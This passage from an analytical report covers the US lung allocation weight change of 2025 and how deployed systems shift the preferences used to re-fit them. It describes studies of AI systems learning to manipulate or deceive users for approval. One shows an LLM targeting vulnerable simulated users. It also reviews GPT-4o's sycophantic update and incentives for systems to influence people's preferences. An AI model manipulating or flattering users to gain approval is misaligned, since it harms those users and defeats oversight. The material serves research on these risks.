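On 20 November, the board used its emergency powers to raise the weight on placement efficiency from 10% to 15%. The other weights shrank in proportion, from 25% to 23.61% and from 15% to 14.17%. The board also replaced the two distance scales with a single, steeper one. It hoped to shorten the typical journey and reduce the number of transplant programmes near the top of each list, which should make the list easier to follow.

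That reasoning is plausible, but the case for an emergency was weak. According to OPTN's (2025) meeting summary, out-of-sequence allocation was already falling, especially for lungs, and nearing its level before the score. OPTN also acknowledged there that the short deadline had limited the modelling. The change took effect on 7 May 2026, 168 days after the vote, which left ample time for the usual comment period of at least 45 days. The whole blood-type correction, including its comment period, had taken less than half as long.

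### What the new distance scale did to the ranking

Two invented candidates illustrate the change. P has 45 points, excluding those for distance, and is at a hospital 1,000 nautical miles from the donor. Q has 42 and is 100 miles away.

Under the old formula, P received 7.18 of the 10 distance points and Q received 8.84, so P led by 52.2 to 50.8. The new formula first multiplies their other points by 85/90, which leaves P with 42.5 and Q with 39.67. P then receives 3.75 of the 15 distance points and Q receives 13.2, so Q leads by 52.9 to 46.3.

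The published formulas also make it possible to change the weight and the scale separately.

| Weight on efficiency | Distance scale | P | Q | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Old | 52.2 | 50.8 | P by 1.3 |
| 15% | Old | 53.3 | 52.9 | P by 0.3 |
| 10% | New | 47.5 | 50.8 | Q by 3.3 |
| 15% | New | 46.3 | 52.9 | Q by 6.6 |

Changing the scale alone would have put Q ahead of P, but raising the weight alone would not have. The 900-mile difference used to be worth 1.66 points and is now worth 9.45, nearly six times as much, although the weight itself rose by only half.

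The new scale affects mainly candidates who are more than 400 miles from the donor.

| Distance (nautical miles) | Old scale, out of 10 | Old scale if worth 15 | New scale, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.00 | 15.00 | 15.00 |
| 100 | 8.84 | 13.26 | 13.20 |
| 400 | 8.43 | 12.65 | 12.75 |
| 700 | 7.90 | 11.86 | 8.25 |
| 1,000 | 7.18 | 10.77 | 3.75 |

Up to 400 miles, the new scale gives almost the same points as the old one would have at the higher weight. Beyond that, points fall so quickly that a candidate 1,000 miles away now gets fewer points out of 15 than she used to get out of 10. Candidates at the same distance keep their order, because all their other points shrink by the same factor. Children also keep a large advantage, since a child 1,000 miles away gains 18.9 points for her age, twice the lead that an adult 100 miles away has over her on distance.

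The board's resolution, as OPTN printed it, specifies the increase to 15% but doesn't mention the distance scale. The accompanying paper describes the new scale as part of what the board approved. Someone who read only the resolution would have missed the new scale, which is the part of the change that moves Q ahead of P.

Changing the score can also change the effect of fixed cut-offs elsewhere in the rules. For example, the 2021 design offered a donor's available kidney or liver along with the lungs to candidates who scored at least 28. A candidate 1,000 miles away who has 21.5 points before distance is counted scores 28.7 under the old formula and 24.1 under the new one. She would lose that offer unless OPTN also adjusted the cut-off.

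### The objections

The Lung Transplant Foundation, a patient charity, has led the opposition. Its *Protect the Future of Lung Transplantation* (2026) states that the lung committee voted unanimously against the change, citing the committee's summary of a meeting on 17 November 2025. The meeting's agenda, published by OPTN (2025), included a vote on whether to recommend the proposal to the board. Directors of lung transplant programmes in California and Washington also report the committee's opposition, on the comment page for OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*. They want the change suspended because they expect it to reduce access for their patients and widen geographic disparities.

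The Foundation also warns that more high-risk and hard-to-match patients will die while waiting. In the 2021 simulations with equal survival weights, raising the weight on efficiency from 10% to 15% increased waiting-list deaths from 260 to 269 and cut the median distance from 353 nautical miles to 283. But that version took the extra weight entirely from the two survival goals, contained the blood-type error and used the old distance scales, which were much less harsh on remote candidates than the new formula's. These differences make the nine extra deaths too rough an estimate to use as a forecast for the new formula.

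According to the Lung Transplant Foundation, the International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation argues that a major change needs rigorous evidence that the problem exists and that the remedy works. The board had some evidence of the problem, but its evidence for the remedy was a correlation with the 2023 score and some hurried modelling. OPTN concedes that the change "will not completely alleviate" out-of-sequence allocation.

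One commenter, Neeraj Sinha, who works at a member institution but wrote in a personal capacity, first criticised the new weights and later supported them. He argues that a larger weight on distance could reduce the incentive to list patients and then keep them waiting while they are extremely ill. He accepts that waiting-list deaths might rise at first, but argues that patients treated earlier in their illness could live longer overall. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but he doesn't estimate the size of the effect. He also correctly points out that the proportional cut preserves the balance among the other attributes, though he remains worried about type O patients.

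A board can legitimately overrule its specialists. This board is responsible for whether people follow the rules for every organ, which a committee concerned only with lungs may undervalue. But to overrule the committee on a trade-off between distance and medical need, the board needed either better evidence about the consequences or a better mandate from the people affected, and it had neither.

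### Neither revision measured a change in public values

The committee made the 2023 correction because a faulty simulation had led it to set the points too low for its original aim of helping type O patients. The 2025 change responded to how hospitals and procurement organisations were using the list. OPTN did not justify either change by asking people about their priorities again, so neither is evidence of preference drift.

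The 2025 change moved the weights away from the views of most 2020 respondents, who had ranked efficiency low. This doesn't show the board was wrong, because the respondents were judging efficiency as a goal in itself, while the board treated it as a means of getting people to follow the list. Respondents who learned that a complicated list was leading to skipped patients might give efficiency more weight, even if they cared about fairness as much as before. They might also prefer stricter enforcement, which no weight can represent.

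The public comments can't settle this. The Foundation supplied a template letter, and nearly 350 people had used its online tool before the final push for submissions. People who respond to a campaign aren't a representative sample, and the template didn't require them to trade one goal against another. The comments do identify harms that OPTN should investigate. In a new survey, a broader sample of people could say how much sicker a patient 1,000 miles away must be to go ahead of one 100 miles away. Their answers would test the weight and the distance scale together.

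### Monitoring and expiry

OPTN's monitoring plan divides the record into five periods. One covers 5 August 2025 to 6 May 2026, when people in the system had become more aware of out-of-sequence allocation. The latest begins on 7 May 2026, when the new formula took effect. Separating them makes sense because out-of-sequence allocation was already falling before the formula changed, so a further fall would be weak evidence for the new formula unless it was clearly faster.

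The committee is due to receive selected figures every month and detailed reports every three months. These will include deaths and removals from the waiting list by blood type, height, antibodies and region, and transplants by distance and by how isolated the hospital is. Because the new scale changes little below 400 miles, any loss of access should appear first at isolated hospitals.

The emergency resolution required OPTN to seek public comment within six months of the effective date, and set the change to expire after twelve months unless the board adopts, amends or replaces it following the comments. The comment period closed on 3 July 2026, and no decision had appeared by early September. The expiry date is slightly unclear because the resolution took effect "upon notice to the OPTN membership". The change would lapse in May 2027 if the twelve months run from 7 May 2026, or in November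 2026 if they run from the vote.

An expiry clause removes the usual advantage of the current weights, because the board has to act to keep them. If the board does nothing, the score returns, without any new approval, to the weights a committee chose in 2021 after hearing from 196 volunteers.

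## How a system can shape the preferences used to re-fit it

When the invented city surveys its residents again, they have lived with policy A for several years, and the experience may have changed what they want. An induced shift is a change in stakeholders' preferences that the deployed system caused. If the city installs the weights from its new survey, it may be fitting the service to preferences the service helped create.

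### Five ways the system can affect the next survey

Habituation is the most familiar way a system can shape these preferences. Policy A treats districts fairly evenly but saves little energy. Residents organise their lives around even treatment and would object to losing it, so they may give equity more weight than they would have after several years of policy C.

People can also lower their expectations. A resident who asked for energy savings for years without result may decide that they don't matter much. Philosophers call such preferences adaptive. Her survey answers look the same as those of a neighbour who never cared about energy.

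People the system serves badly may move away or stop answering surveys. Suppose 60% of residents put 0.10 of their weight on sustainability and 40% put 0.35 on it, for an average of 0.20. If a quarter of the second group drops out in this way, the average among the rest falls to about 0.183, even though nobody has changed their mind.

A questionnaire that shows the current weights can bias answers towards them, an effect called anchoring. If the form prints the current weight of 0.20 and residents who favour 0.40 move only 60% of the way there, the survey will record 0.32. In the Swiss wastewater study, the order of the questions changed people's answers more than the passage of two years did, so a printed number could plausibly affect answers too.

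When a system learns from ratings, some of its actions may earn approval by changing people's views or flattering them. Training strengthens whatever earned high ratings, so the system can learn to do this without anyone intending it.

| Route | What moves the survey result | Must the system learn? |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | People's priorities | No |
| Lowered expectations | People's priorities | No |
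| Departure | Who answers | No |
| Anchoring | How people answer | No |
| Optimisation for approval | People's priorities, or only their ratings | Yes |

A fixed formula such as the lung allocation score could produce every effect in the table except the last. Anchoring doesn't change people's priorities, so it isn't strictly an induced shift, but like one, it biases the new weights towards the old ones. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) describes a similar loop in recommender systems, whose outputs influence behaviour that then becomes training data. The systems work as designed, but they optimise clicks and viewing time, which can differ from what people value.

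### A simple model of the loop

The following model is illustrative, and its numbers are invented. Let p be residents' average weight on sustainability, w the deployed weight, and n the weight they would want if the system had no effect on them. Each month, p moves part of the way towards both:

change in p = 0.2(w − p) + 0.1(n − p).

The preferred weight p stops changing when the two pulls on it cancel, at p = ⅔w + ⅓n, where w is the deployed weight and n is the weight people would otherwise want. If w is 0.20 and n is 0.40, p gets very close to its final value of about 0.267 within a year. If the city then deploys 0.267 and waits, the next survey gives about 0.311. The table assumes that all the added weight comes from equity.

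| Survey | Deployed weight | Survey result | Remaining gap to 0.40 | Best policy under the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.267 | 0.133 | B |
| 2 | 0.267 | 0.311 | 0.089 | B |
| 3 | 0.311 | 0.341 | 0.059 | B |
| 4 | 0.341 | 0.360 | 0.040 | C |

The gap closes by a third each round. With a survey every 24 months, the city would take eight years to adopt policy C, which residents would have preferred from the start if the service hadn't influenced them. An analyst looking at the first survey would see a small drift of 0.067 and miss two thirds of the true difference.

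Revising the weights more often would help, because people would have less time to get used to each set. If the city could measure p exactly and update w every month, the gap would shrink by a tenth each month, to 0.016 after two years, compared with 0.133 after a single 24-month round. Real monthly surveys would be expensive and noisy, so this is the most the city could gain.

Without the independent pull towards n, p settles at w. Whether the city deploys 0.20 or 0.60, the survey returns the same value and the tracking error is zero. An operator would reasonably conclude that residents agreed with the weights, without learning that they would have come to agree with almost any others.

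The model also assumes that people respond to the weight itself, but they experience the policy. Suppose policy B, once in place, pulls residents towards a weight of 0.294, the middle of the range in which B is best. Their answers then settle at about 0.33, just below the 0.344 at which C becomes the best policy, so the city keeps B however many surveys it runs.

### Stable points in performative prediction

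Researchers call a prediction performative when it changes the outcome it predicts. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, gives the example of a video platform that predicts how long people will watch each video. The platform displays videos with long predicted viewing times more prominently, so people watch them for longer, and it then retrains on the new viewing times.

*Performative Prediction* (2020) introduced the general framework, in which a model is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that its own deployment produces. Retraining then leaves it unchanged. In the city, a weight is stable if the next survey produces the same weight. The only stable weight is 0.40 when both pulls operate, but if the deployed weight is the only pull, every weight is stable. An unchanged survey result then can't show that the weight is right.

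Repeated retraining converges when the model's effect on the data is small enough. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the condition as ε < α/β, where ε is the sensitivity of the data to the model, α is a lower limit on the curvature of the loss, and β is an upper limit on how quickly its slope changes. For squared error, α/β is 1. In the city, raising the deployed weight by 0.1 raises the survey result by 0.067, so ε is ⅔, which is below 1, and retraining converges.

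Hardt uses a model of the same form as the city's, though with α and β in different roles:

new result = α × stable signal + β × deployed value.

The stable signal is the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the model, such as a video's quality. The city has α = ⅓ and β = ⅔, with n as the stable signal. Hardt proves that retraining converges whenever β lies between −1 and 1. For stronger positive feedback, a sufficient penalty on large predictions makes retraining converge to a multiple of the stable signal. Both results assume that a stable signal exists. That is reasonable for a video's quality but less certain for weights, because someone who has always lived with a service may have no view of it that the service didn't help form.

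Feedback also magnifies other errors. If the questionnaire's wording lowers every result by 0.02, the city's weight settles at 0.34 instead of 0.40. The total error of 0.06 is three times the error in a single survey because each survey's error adds to what remains of the earlier ones.

According to Hardt, two updates are enough to separate the system's influence from the stable signal. The city's weight rose by 0.067 in the first round and by two thirds as much, 0.044, in the second, so β is ⅔. Subtracting ⅔ × 0.200 from 0.267 leaves 0.133, and dividing that by 1 − ⅔ gives a weight of 0.40. In principle, the city could install this weight and skip the remaining rounds.

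Survey error makes this shortcut unreliable. With 400 respondents, the standard error of a result is about 0.01. The calculation would give 0.56 if the second survey came out 0.01 too high, and 0.34 if it came out 0.01 too low. The calculation also assumes that what people would otherwise want stays constant. Hardt shows that if the stable signal or the strength of feedback varies over time, two updates are no longer enough to identify the feedback without further assumptions. The method is therefore poorly suited to an operator who suspects preference drift.

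The original framework assumes the population responds only to the current model. In *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020) let the response also depend on the population's present state, as it does when residents' priorities adjust month by month. They establish when two retraining methods converge under this assumption and study groups that adapt to a new model at different speeds. If owners get used to a policy within months and tenants take years, an early survey will measure the two groups at different stages of adjustment.

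### Dynamic Reward MDPs

Performative prediction describes where repeated updating leads. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies whether a system that plans ahead could score better by changing people's preferences, which performative prediction doesn't cover.

A Dynamic Reward MDP extends the Markov decision process (MDP), the usual model in reinforcement learning. An MDP specifies the possible states of the world, the available actions, the probability that each action leads to each new state, and a reward function that scores every step. A Dynamic Reward MDP adds a set of cognitive states, each written θ and each with its own reward function. A cognitive state includes anything that affects how a person judges an action, such as preferences, beliefs or emotions. Actions can change θ as well as the world, so the same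 action may receive a different score later. In the city, θ would be the residents' weight vector.

In one of their examples, a weight changes through habituation. A person and a robot make onion soup in a video game. Besides the team's score, the person gets θ points for each onion she puts in a pot and 1 − θ for each plate of soup she delivers. Doing a job makes her like it more, so each onion moves θ halfway to 1 and each plate moves it halfway to 0. If she begins by caring only about plates, θ rises from 0 to 0.5 after one onion and to 0.75 after two.

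Carroll and colleagues measure influence by comparing how θ evolves under the system with how it would evolve if the system always did nothing. Any difference in the probabilities counts as influence, even if it is an accidental side effect. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that maximises it influences the person.

A city has to run some policy, so "doing nothing" is hard to define. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) instead measures preference change against a chosen reference policy. The city could use the service that policy A replaced as the reference, although residents had presumably adapted to that service too.

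### When current evaluations reward influence

Suppose a system maximises the total of people's evaluations, with each step judged by the preferences they have at that moment. Carroll and colleagues show how this objective can reward the system for influencing those preferences, even though it seems respectful to let people judge each moment as they live through it.

In one example, a system can leave a man called Bob alone or show him conspiracy theories, which turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob originally scores being left alone at 10 and being shown the theories at −100. Once he believes them, he scores being shown more at 100.

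| Steps | Total from leaving Bob alone | Total from influencing him |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

A system that plans over three or more steps therefore does best by converting Bob. Carroll and colleagues argue that having Bob give the first step a much lower score, to reflect how much he dreads the change, wouldn't solve the problem. The converted Bob could then raise his own scores, and each could keep making his scores more extreme to outweigh the other's. Adding their scores assumes that a point means the same to both, and nothing in the model justifies that assumption.

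The objective can even favour an action that a person opposes in both cognitive states. In another example, a person scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0 before the change. After it, she scores inaction at 25 and influence at 20. She prefers inaction by five points in both states, but keeping her influenced earns 20 per step, while leaving her alone earns 5.

A weighted sum creates the same incentive. Under the city's original weights, the best policy scores 63. If residents cared only about sustainability, policy C would score 90, the highest score any of the three policies can get under any weights. Suppose a system could change residents' priorities and maximised scores over many years, using the weights residents held at the time. It would do best by making them care only about sustainability and choosing policy C, which is the worst of the three policies under their original weights.

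Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem about long planning horizons. It applies under these conditions:

1. The process has a finite number of states and actions, and each action has a certain outcome.
2. The person has two possible reward functions and starts with the first.
3. The system can bring about the second by taking a particular action in a state that it can reach, and the person can never change back.
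4. Some policy earns a higher long-run average reward after the change, judged by the second reward function, than any policy can earn by never causing the change, judged by the first.

If the horizon is long enough, every policy that maximises current evaluations influences the person, because the loss from changing their preferences is fixed but the gain grows with every step. For example, if changing someone's preferences loses 100 points in total and then gains an extra 2 points a month, the gain makes up for the loss after 50 months.

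The theorem doesn't cover Bob's case, because he recovers when the system leaves him alone, although the arithmetic is similar. Real people also have more than two possible sets of preferences and respond less predictably. The theorem proves that the incentive exists in a broad class of simple models, but it doesn't show how often real systems act on it.

Shortening the system's planning horizon doesn't reliably remove the problem. A recommender that optimizes only for the next click may choose clickbait, because its objective doesn't count the loss of trust that follows.

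### When initial evaluations keep people as they were

A system with frozen weights scores every later outcome by people's original preferences. This can give it a reason to stop those preferences from changing, even though it gains nothing by making people easier to please.

In the soup game, suppose the designers fit the robot when the person cares only about plates. If she puts an onion in a pot, θ rises to 0.5 and she may start spending more time on onions and less on plates. The robot then earns less by her original preferences, so it gains by blocking her way to the onions, even when using an onion would have helped the team.

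Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. It also affects Bob if the system first learns his preferences after he has become a conspiracy theorist. If he then recovers by chance, the best policy according to the preferences it first learned is to make him a conspiracy theorist again, even though he now objects.

A system that acts on people's initial evaluations can also push them away from their original preferences. For example, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant fitted to his original ambition makes him a poet and keeps encouraging him, even though he now scores every step at −10.

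Few public services could plan in this way. A fixed formula can't detect that someone is about to change her mind and act to prevent it. But it can still keep people's preferences where they were by getting them used to its results and lowering their expectations, and a later survey would look much the same.

### Why periodic retraining may not help

Retraining works when people dislike what the system has done to them. When Carroll and colleagues let the system replan using the person's current preferences, it stops encouraging Derek, who is unhappy as a poet. But it keeps influencing the converted Bob, who asks for more. The danger is therefore greatest when people have come to like the result, and a satisfaction survey would not reveal the problem in those cases.

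Retraining can make a short-sighted system behave like one that plans ahead. Carroll and colleagues consider a recommender that picks each item by its predicted long-term results, such as the length of the whole viewing session. It doesn't plan ahead, but its training data include everything users did after seeing an item, and so reflect any change in their tastes. The researchers show that, under mild assumptions, repeated deployment and retraining lead to the same policy as long-horizon reinforcement learning. A city that chose its measures by predicted satisfaction two years later, and updated the predictions each year, could drift towards the same result.

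Influencing someone's preferences isn't always bad. Carroll and colleagues describe a digital trainer that nudges a woman called Diana to exercise. She dislikes the nudges when she is tired but wants them once she is energised. The scores are the same as in Bob's example, yet many people would approve of the trainer and object to the conspiracy theories, so we can't tell from the scores alone which changes in preference are acceptable.

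### Evidence that AI systems change what people want

A field experiment on the social network X provides some of the best evidence about how a system affects people's priorities. In 2023, Gauthier and three colleagues randomly assigned active US users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks (*The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, 2026). Nearly 5,000 people took part, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026). Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved users' opinions in a conservative direction, particularly on policy priorities, the criminal investigations into Donald Trump, and the war in Ukraine.

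*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* quotes a passage reporting a 4.7 percentage point increase in the likelihood of prioritising issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. An effect of similar size in the city might be small compared with its thresholds. If 4.7% of residents each moved 0.3 of their weight from equity to sustainability, the average weights on those two objectives would each change by 0.014, about a third of the shift that would displace policy A.

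Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect in the other direction. People had begun following conservative activists' accounts while using the algorithm, and they kept following them after it was switched off. Gauthier notes that earlier experiments that switched off the algorithm on Meta's platforms had found no political effects. If exposure has lasting effects, a null result from switching a system off doesn't prove that the system never had an influence. For the same reason, suspending a city's service for a few weeks can't show what residents would have wanted without it.

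Chatbots can shift preferences too, at least for a few weeks. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 Americans to one of three chatbots or to none. A sycophantic chatbot affirmed people's views, a challenging one questioned them, and a neutral one presented several perspectives. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks.

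People generally preferred to take their problems to close friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group. The sycophantic group was also less satisfied with real-life social interactions (5.51 against 5.70), although people spent about as much time with others as before. Both effects are small, about a fifth of a standard deviation.

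In a separate experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people tried all three chatbots, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. A company that selected its chatbot by users' choices would therefore pick the version that had weakened people's preference for human advice. The two findings come from different participants, so they don't show one person's preferences changing and then influencing the next version.

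User ratings can likewise favour systems that influence users' attitudes. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which agreeable models made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. Users still rated those models' responses higher in quality and were more willing to use the models again.

### Training on approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) tested what a language model learns when training rewards it for users' approval. Some of the simulated users in a therapy setting would give positive feedback to harmful responses. Even when they were only 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from cues in the conversation and behave harmfully towards them, while treating most other users normally.

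A citywide average would hide harm to such a small group, and the average rating might even rise if those people rated the service highly. Because the experiment used simulated users, it can't show how common such people are, but it does show that a large, sensible majority doesn't protect them.

OpenAI found a related problem in ChatGPT, which it said 500 million people used each week. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update that made GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that training combines several reward signals, whose relative weights shape the model's behaviour. The update had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

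OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Adding any term to a weighted sum reduces the relative influence of the others. The company called this explanation an early assessment and also named changes to memory and to how recent the data was as possible contributors.

OpenAI's usual checks didn't stop the release. Automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results. It had no test specifically for sycophancy before release. It changed the model's instructions late on 27 April, began a full rollback on 28 April, and finished about 24 hours later.

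OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, says that the company focused too much on short-term feedback and didn't fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The case is good evidence that approval can reward behaviour the operator considers harmful. It provides little evidence about lasting changes in users' preferences, because OpenAI published no measurements of them and most people had the update for only a few days.

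### Short-term opinions and lasting weights

A person can change her opinion without changing her weights. Someone who sees more posts about crime may name crime as a priority only because it is on her mind, or because she now believes it is rising. To show a lasting change in weights, researchers would have to measure the same trade-offs before and after exposure, compare users of the system with non-users, and measure again long after exposure ended.

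The X experiment comes closest to this standard, since it measured priorities and found effects that outlasted the use of the algorithm. But it found no detectable effect on party identification. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that opinions on current issues may shift quickly, while deeper political identities may take much longer than several weeks to change. The effects found so far could be the start of a lasting change or the most that a feed can produce.

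None of these studies documents the full loop for elicited objective weights. That would require researchers to elicit weights, deploy a system based on them, show that it changed people's weights, install the revised ones, and observe what happened next. In the kidney studies, people answered repeated questions about a system that didn't exist. NICE surveyed the public again after 33 years, but nobody separated the effect of its decisions from the effects of everything else that had changed. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) uses a model to examine populations whose AI systems hold them to their past preferences. It argues that such systems become steadily less suited to a changing environment, but a model can't supply the missing measurements.

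The strengths of 0.2 and 0.1 in the city's model are therefore guesses, and the results depend heavily on them. A survey recovers a third of the gap if the system's pull is twice as strong as the independent pull, but only a tenth if it is nine times as strong.

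## Re-estimating weights without rewarding influence

The invented city's survey gives sustainability a weight of 0.267, but the answers don't show that residents would have wanted 0.40 if the service had never affected them. To learn that, the city needs answers from people the service hasn't influenced.

### Comparison groups

The simplest design is to pick some residents by lottery, leave them out of the service for a while, and survey everyone at the same time. In the feedback model, the unexposed group eventually reports 0.40 and the exposed group about 0.267, so the service has lowered the weight by about 0.133. If the added weight comes from equity, this difference changes the best policy from B at 0.267 to C at 0.40.

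Answers recorded before deployment are cheaper to collect but can't show this on their own. Suppose residents originally gave sustainability a weight of 0.20, which would have risen by 0.20 without the service but rose by only 0.067 with it. An analyst comparing the surveys from before and after deployment would see only the 0.067 rise, and might conclude that the service had made people slightly keener on saving energy. The old answers are still useful for checking whether the exposed and unexposed groups were alike at the start.

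A short trial also understates the influence. In the model, unexposed residents close only a tenth of their remaining gap each month, so the two groups separate slowly.

| Months since the start | Unexposed group | Exposed group | Measured influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.294 | 0.259 | 0.035 |
| 12 | 0.344 | 0.266 | 0.078 |
| 24 | 0.384 | 0.267 | 0.117 |

After six months, the city would detect about a quarter of the final effect.

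A staggered rollout provides a comparison group without permanently excluding anyone. The city introduces the service one district at a time, in random order, and compares the districts that have it with those still waiting. This works only until the last district joins. After that, the city can compare districts with long and short exposure, but if people adjust quickly, both groups will have shifted by nearly the same amount. Residents who know the service is coming may also start to adjust before it arrives.

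Spillover is a bigger problem, because residents in different districts talk to each other, share workplaces and read the same local news. Suppose the unexposed group gets a quarter of the service's influence through these contacts. Its weight then settles at 0.333 instead of 0.40, and the measured influence is half the true figure. The city would also choose the wrong policy for people free of the service's influence, because C is best only above 0.344 and the estimate falls below that. *Constructive Alignment* describes an experiment in which automated agents encouraged cooperation between selected pairs of people in a network, and cooperation rose across the whole network. Comparing towns that are far apart reduces spillover, but distant towns differ in more ways, and there are fewer of them.

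Leaving people out is easiest to defend when the city can't serve everyone at once anyway, since a lottery for the first places is as fair as a queue. It is hard to defend when the service clearly helps people and has room for them. For example, nobody could justify excluding lung patients from the US allocation score to learn how they would weight its goals without it. Sometimes the operator can give everyone the service and withhold only a feature that might influence them, such as a display of the current weights or a message urging them to save energy. This measures the feature's influence but not the effect of living with the service.

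Some systems have no unexposed group. A national health service applies one set of values to every patient, and a large social network affects even people who don't use it. An operator might then compare heavy users with light ones, but people choose how much to use a system. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) explains that people select content partly because of their existing interests, and that the content may then change those interests and so their next selection. A difference between heavy and light users could therefore exist because the system changed their priorities or because their priorities affected how much they used it. Newcomers to the city have had little exposure to its service, but they chose to move there and, like nearly every group that seems unexposed, they have been exposed to something else, in this case another city's service.

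### Six other ways to choose whose preferences count

Even with a perfect comparison group, the city must decide whether to use the weight of 0.267 that residents now hold or the 0.40 they would otherwise have held. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for a system whose users' preferences can change. Judging each step by people's current preferences can reward the system for influencing them, and judging every step by their initial preferences can lead to reward lock-in. Each of the other six objectives avoids some of these problems.

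**Final evaluation** scores every step by the preferences people have at the end and adds up the scores. This assumes that people understand their experiences better in retrospect. But the system can then raise its scores for earlier steps by changing those preferences. Under current evaluations, converting Bob to conspiracy theories is worthwhile only if the system plans at least three steps ahead. Under final evaluation, it is worthwhile after a single step, because Bob's new preferences are also used to score the step that converted him. A city that judges a five-year pilot by a satisfaction survey in its last month is using this objective. Carroll and colleagues see a similarity to the usual training of chatbots on human ratings, since people rate an answer after it may have persuaded or flattered them.

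**Natural shifts** scores each step by the preferences people would have had by then if the system had done nothing. If several sets of preferences were possible, it averages their scores, weighted by how likely each set was. An unexposed comparison group attempts to measure these preferences, so a city that installs 0.40 is following this objective. The objective allows people to change, but only as they would have changed anyway. Derek, who longs to be a poet but would hate the life, would have kept his ambition if left alone, so the system makes him a poet and keeps encouraging him, however miserable he becomes. The unexposed residents could be wrong in the same way, because they have never lived with the service and the exposed residents may have learned something true from it.

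**Constrained real-time reward** returns to current evaluations but allows only policies under which every possible course of people's preferences is exactly as likely as it would be under inaction. The system picks whichever of these policies has the highest total of current evaluations. In most of the examples Carroll and colleagues consider, only inaction meets the condition. Slightly more is possible under the city's feedback model, because the service doesn't influence residents when the deployed weight equals the one they already hold. The city could therefore move its weight along the path that an unexposed group would follow, from 0.20 towards 0.40. But it would have to know that path in advance, and real residents respond to policies as well as weights.

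With **myopic reward**, a system considers only the next step and picks the action that rates highest under people's current preferences. It therefore can't plan to change someone for a later benefit. It can still change people by accident, as when a recommender offers clickbait that gets clicks but makes readers trust it less. It also keeps recommending conspiracy theories to a user who already believes them, and it can't do anything that takes several steps to produce a benefit, such as teaching a difficult subject.

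**Privileged reward** scores every step by a single set of preferences, treated as the right one, and adds up the scores. These might be the preferences people would have if they were calm and fully informed. The objective is sound if the preferences are chosen well, but nobody can survey an idealised population, so whoever runs the system has to choose. Even a plausible choice can lead to a bad outcome, as when privileging Derek's sincere ambition again produces the unhappy poet.

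**ParetoUD** is the most cautious. UD stands for unambiguous desirability, which means that the policy's total result must be at least as good as the result of doing nothing under every set of preferences the person could come to have. Among the policies that pass, the system chooses one that it can't improve under one set of preferences without making it worse under another. The objective never adds scores from different sets of preferences, so it doesn't need a common scale. It does permit some influence. In one example, Taylor can't decide between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Staying stuck is the worst outcome under all the preferences Taylor could come to have, so the system may encourage either career.

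Every possible self has a veto. The tired Diana doesn't want her digital trainer to nudge her, so the trainer must do nothing, even though the energised Diana would want the nudge. The city would have the same problem. Suppose "doing nothing" means keeping policy A, and residents could hold either the original weights or weights of (0.3, 0.3, 0.4).

| Policy | Score at (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | Score at (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) |
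|---|---|---|
| A | 63 | 55 |
| B | 61 | 62 |
| C | 54.5 | 64.5 |

Switching to B would gain 7 points by the second set of weights and lose 2 by the first, so the rule forbids it. The more ways a system could change people, the more vetoes there are, and the more likely that inaction is the only option left. Inaction also favours whatever is already in place, so the same rule would have kept B if B had come first.

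Carroll and colleagues tabulate what each objective would recommend in four of their examples. Where several choices tie, they list the least desirable. They leave out privileged reward because its recommendation depends entirely on which self someone privileges.

| Objective | Bob | Derek | News reader | Diana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final evaluation | Convert him | Encourage poetry until the last step | Real news | Nudge |
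| Natural shifts | Leave him alone | Encourage poetry | Clickbait | No nudge |
| Constrained real-time | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | Real news | No nudge |
| Myopic | Leave him alone unless already converted | Encourage poetry | Clickbait until trust is lost | Nudge only once energised |
| ParetoUD | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | Real news | No nudge |

Constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD avoid every clear harm in the table, but neither helps Diana. Carroll and colleagues assume that the system knows all the preferences a person could have and how they change, so better data wouldn't remove the conflict. They are still fairly hopeful, because people help friends whose wishes change without settling on a theory of whose wishes count.

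### Penalising influence during training

An operator can also accept that a system will influence people and penalize that influence. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried a three-step method for doing this in a simulation.

1. Train a model on records of what users saw and what they chose, so that it can estimate their preferences and predict how these would change under a recommender that nobody has deployed yet.
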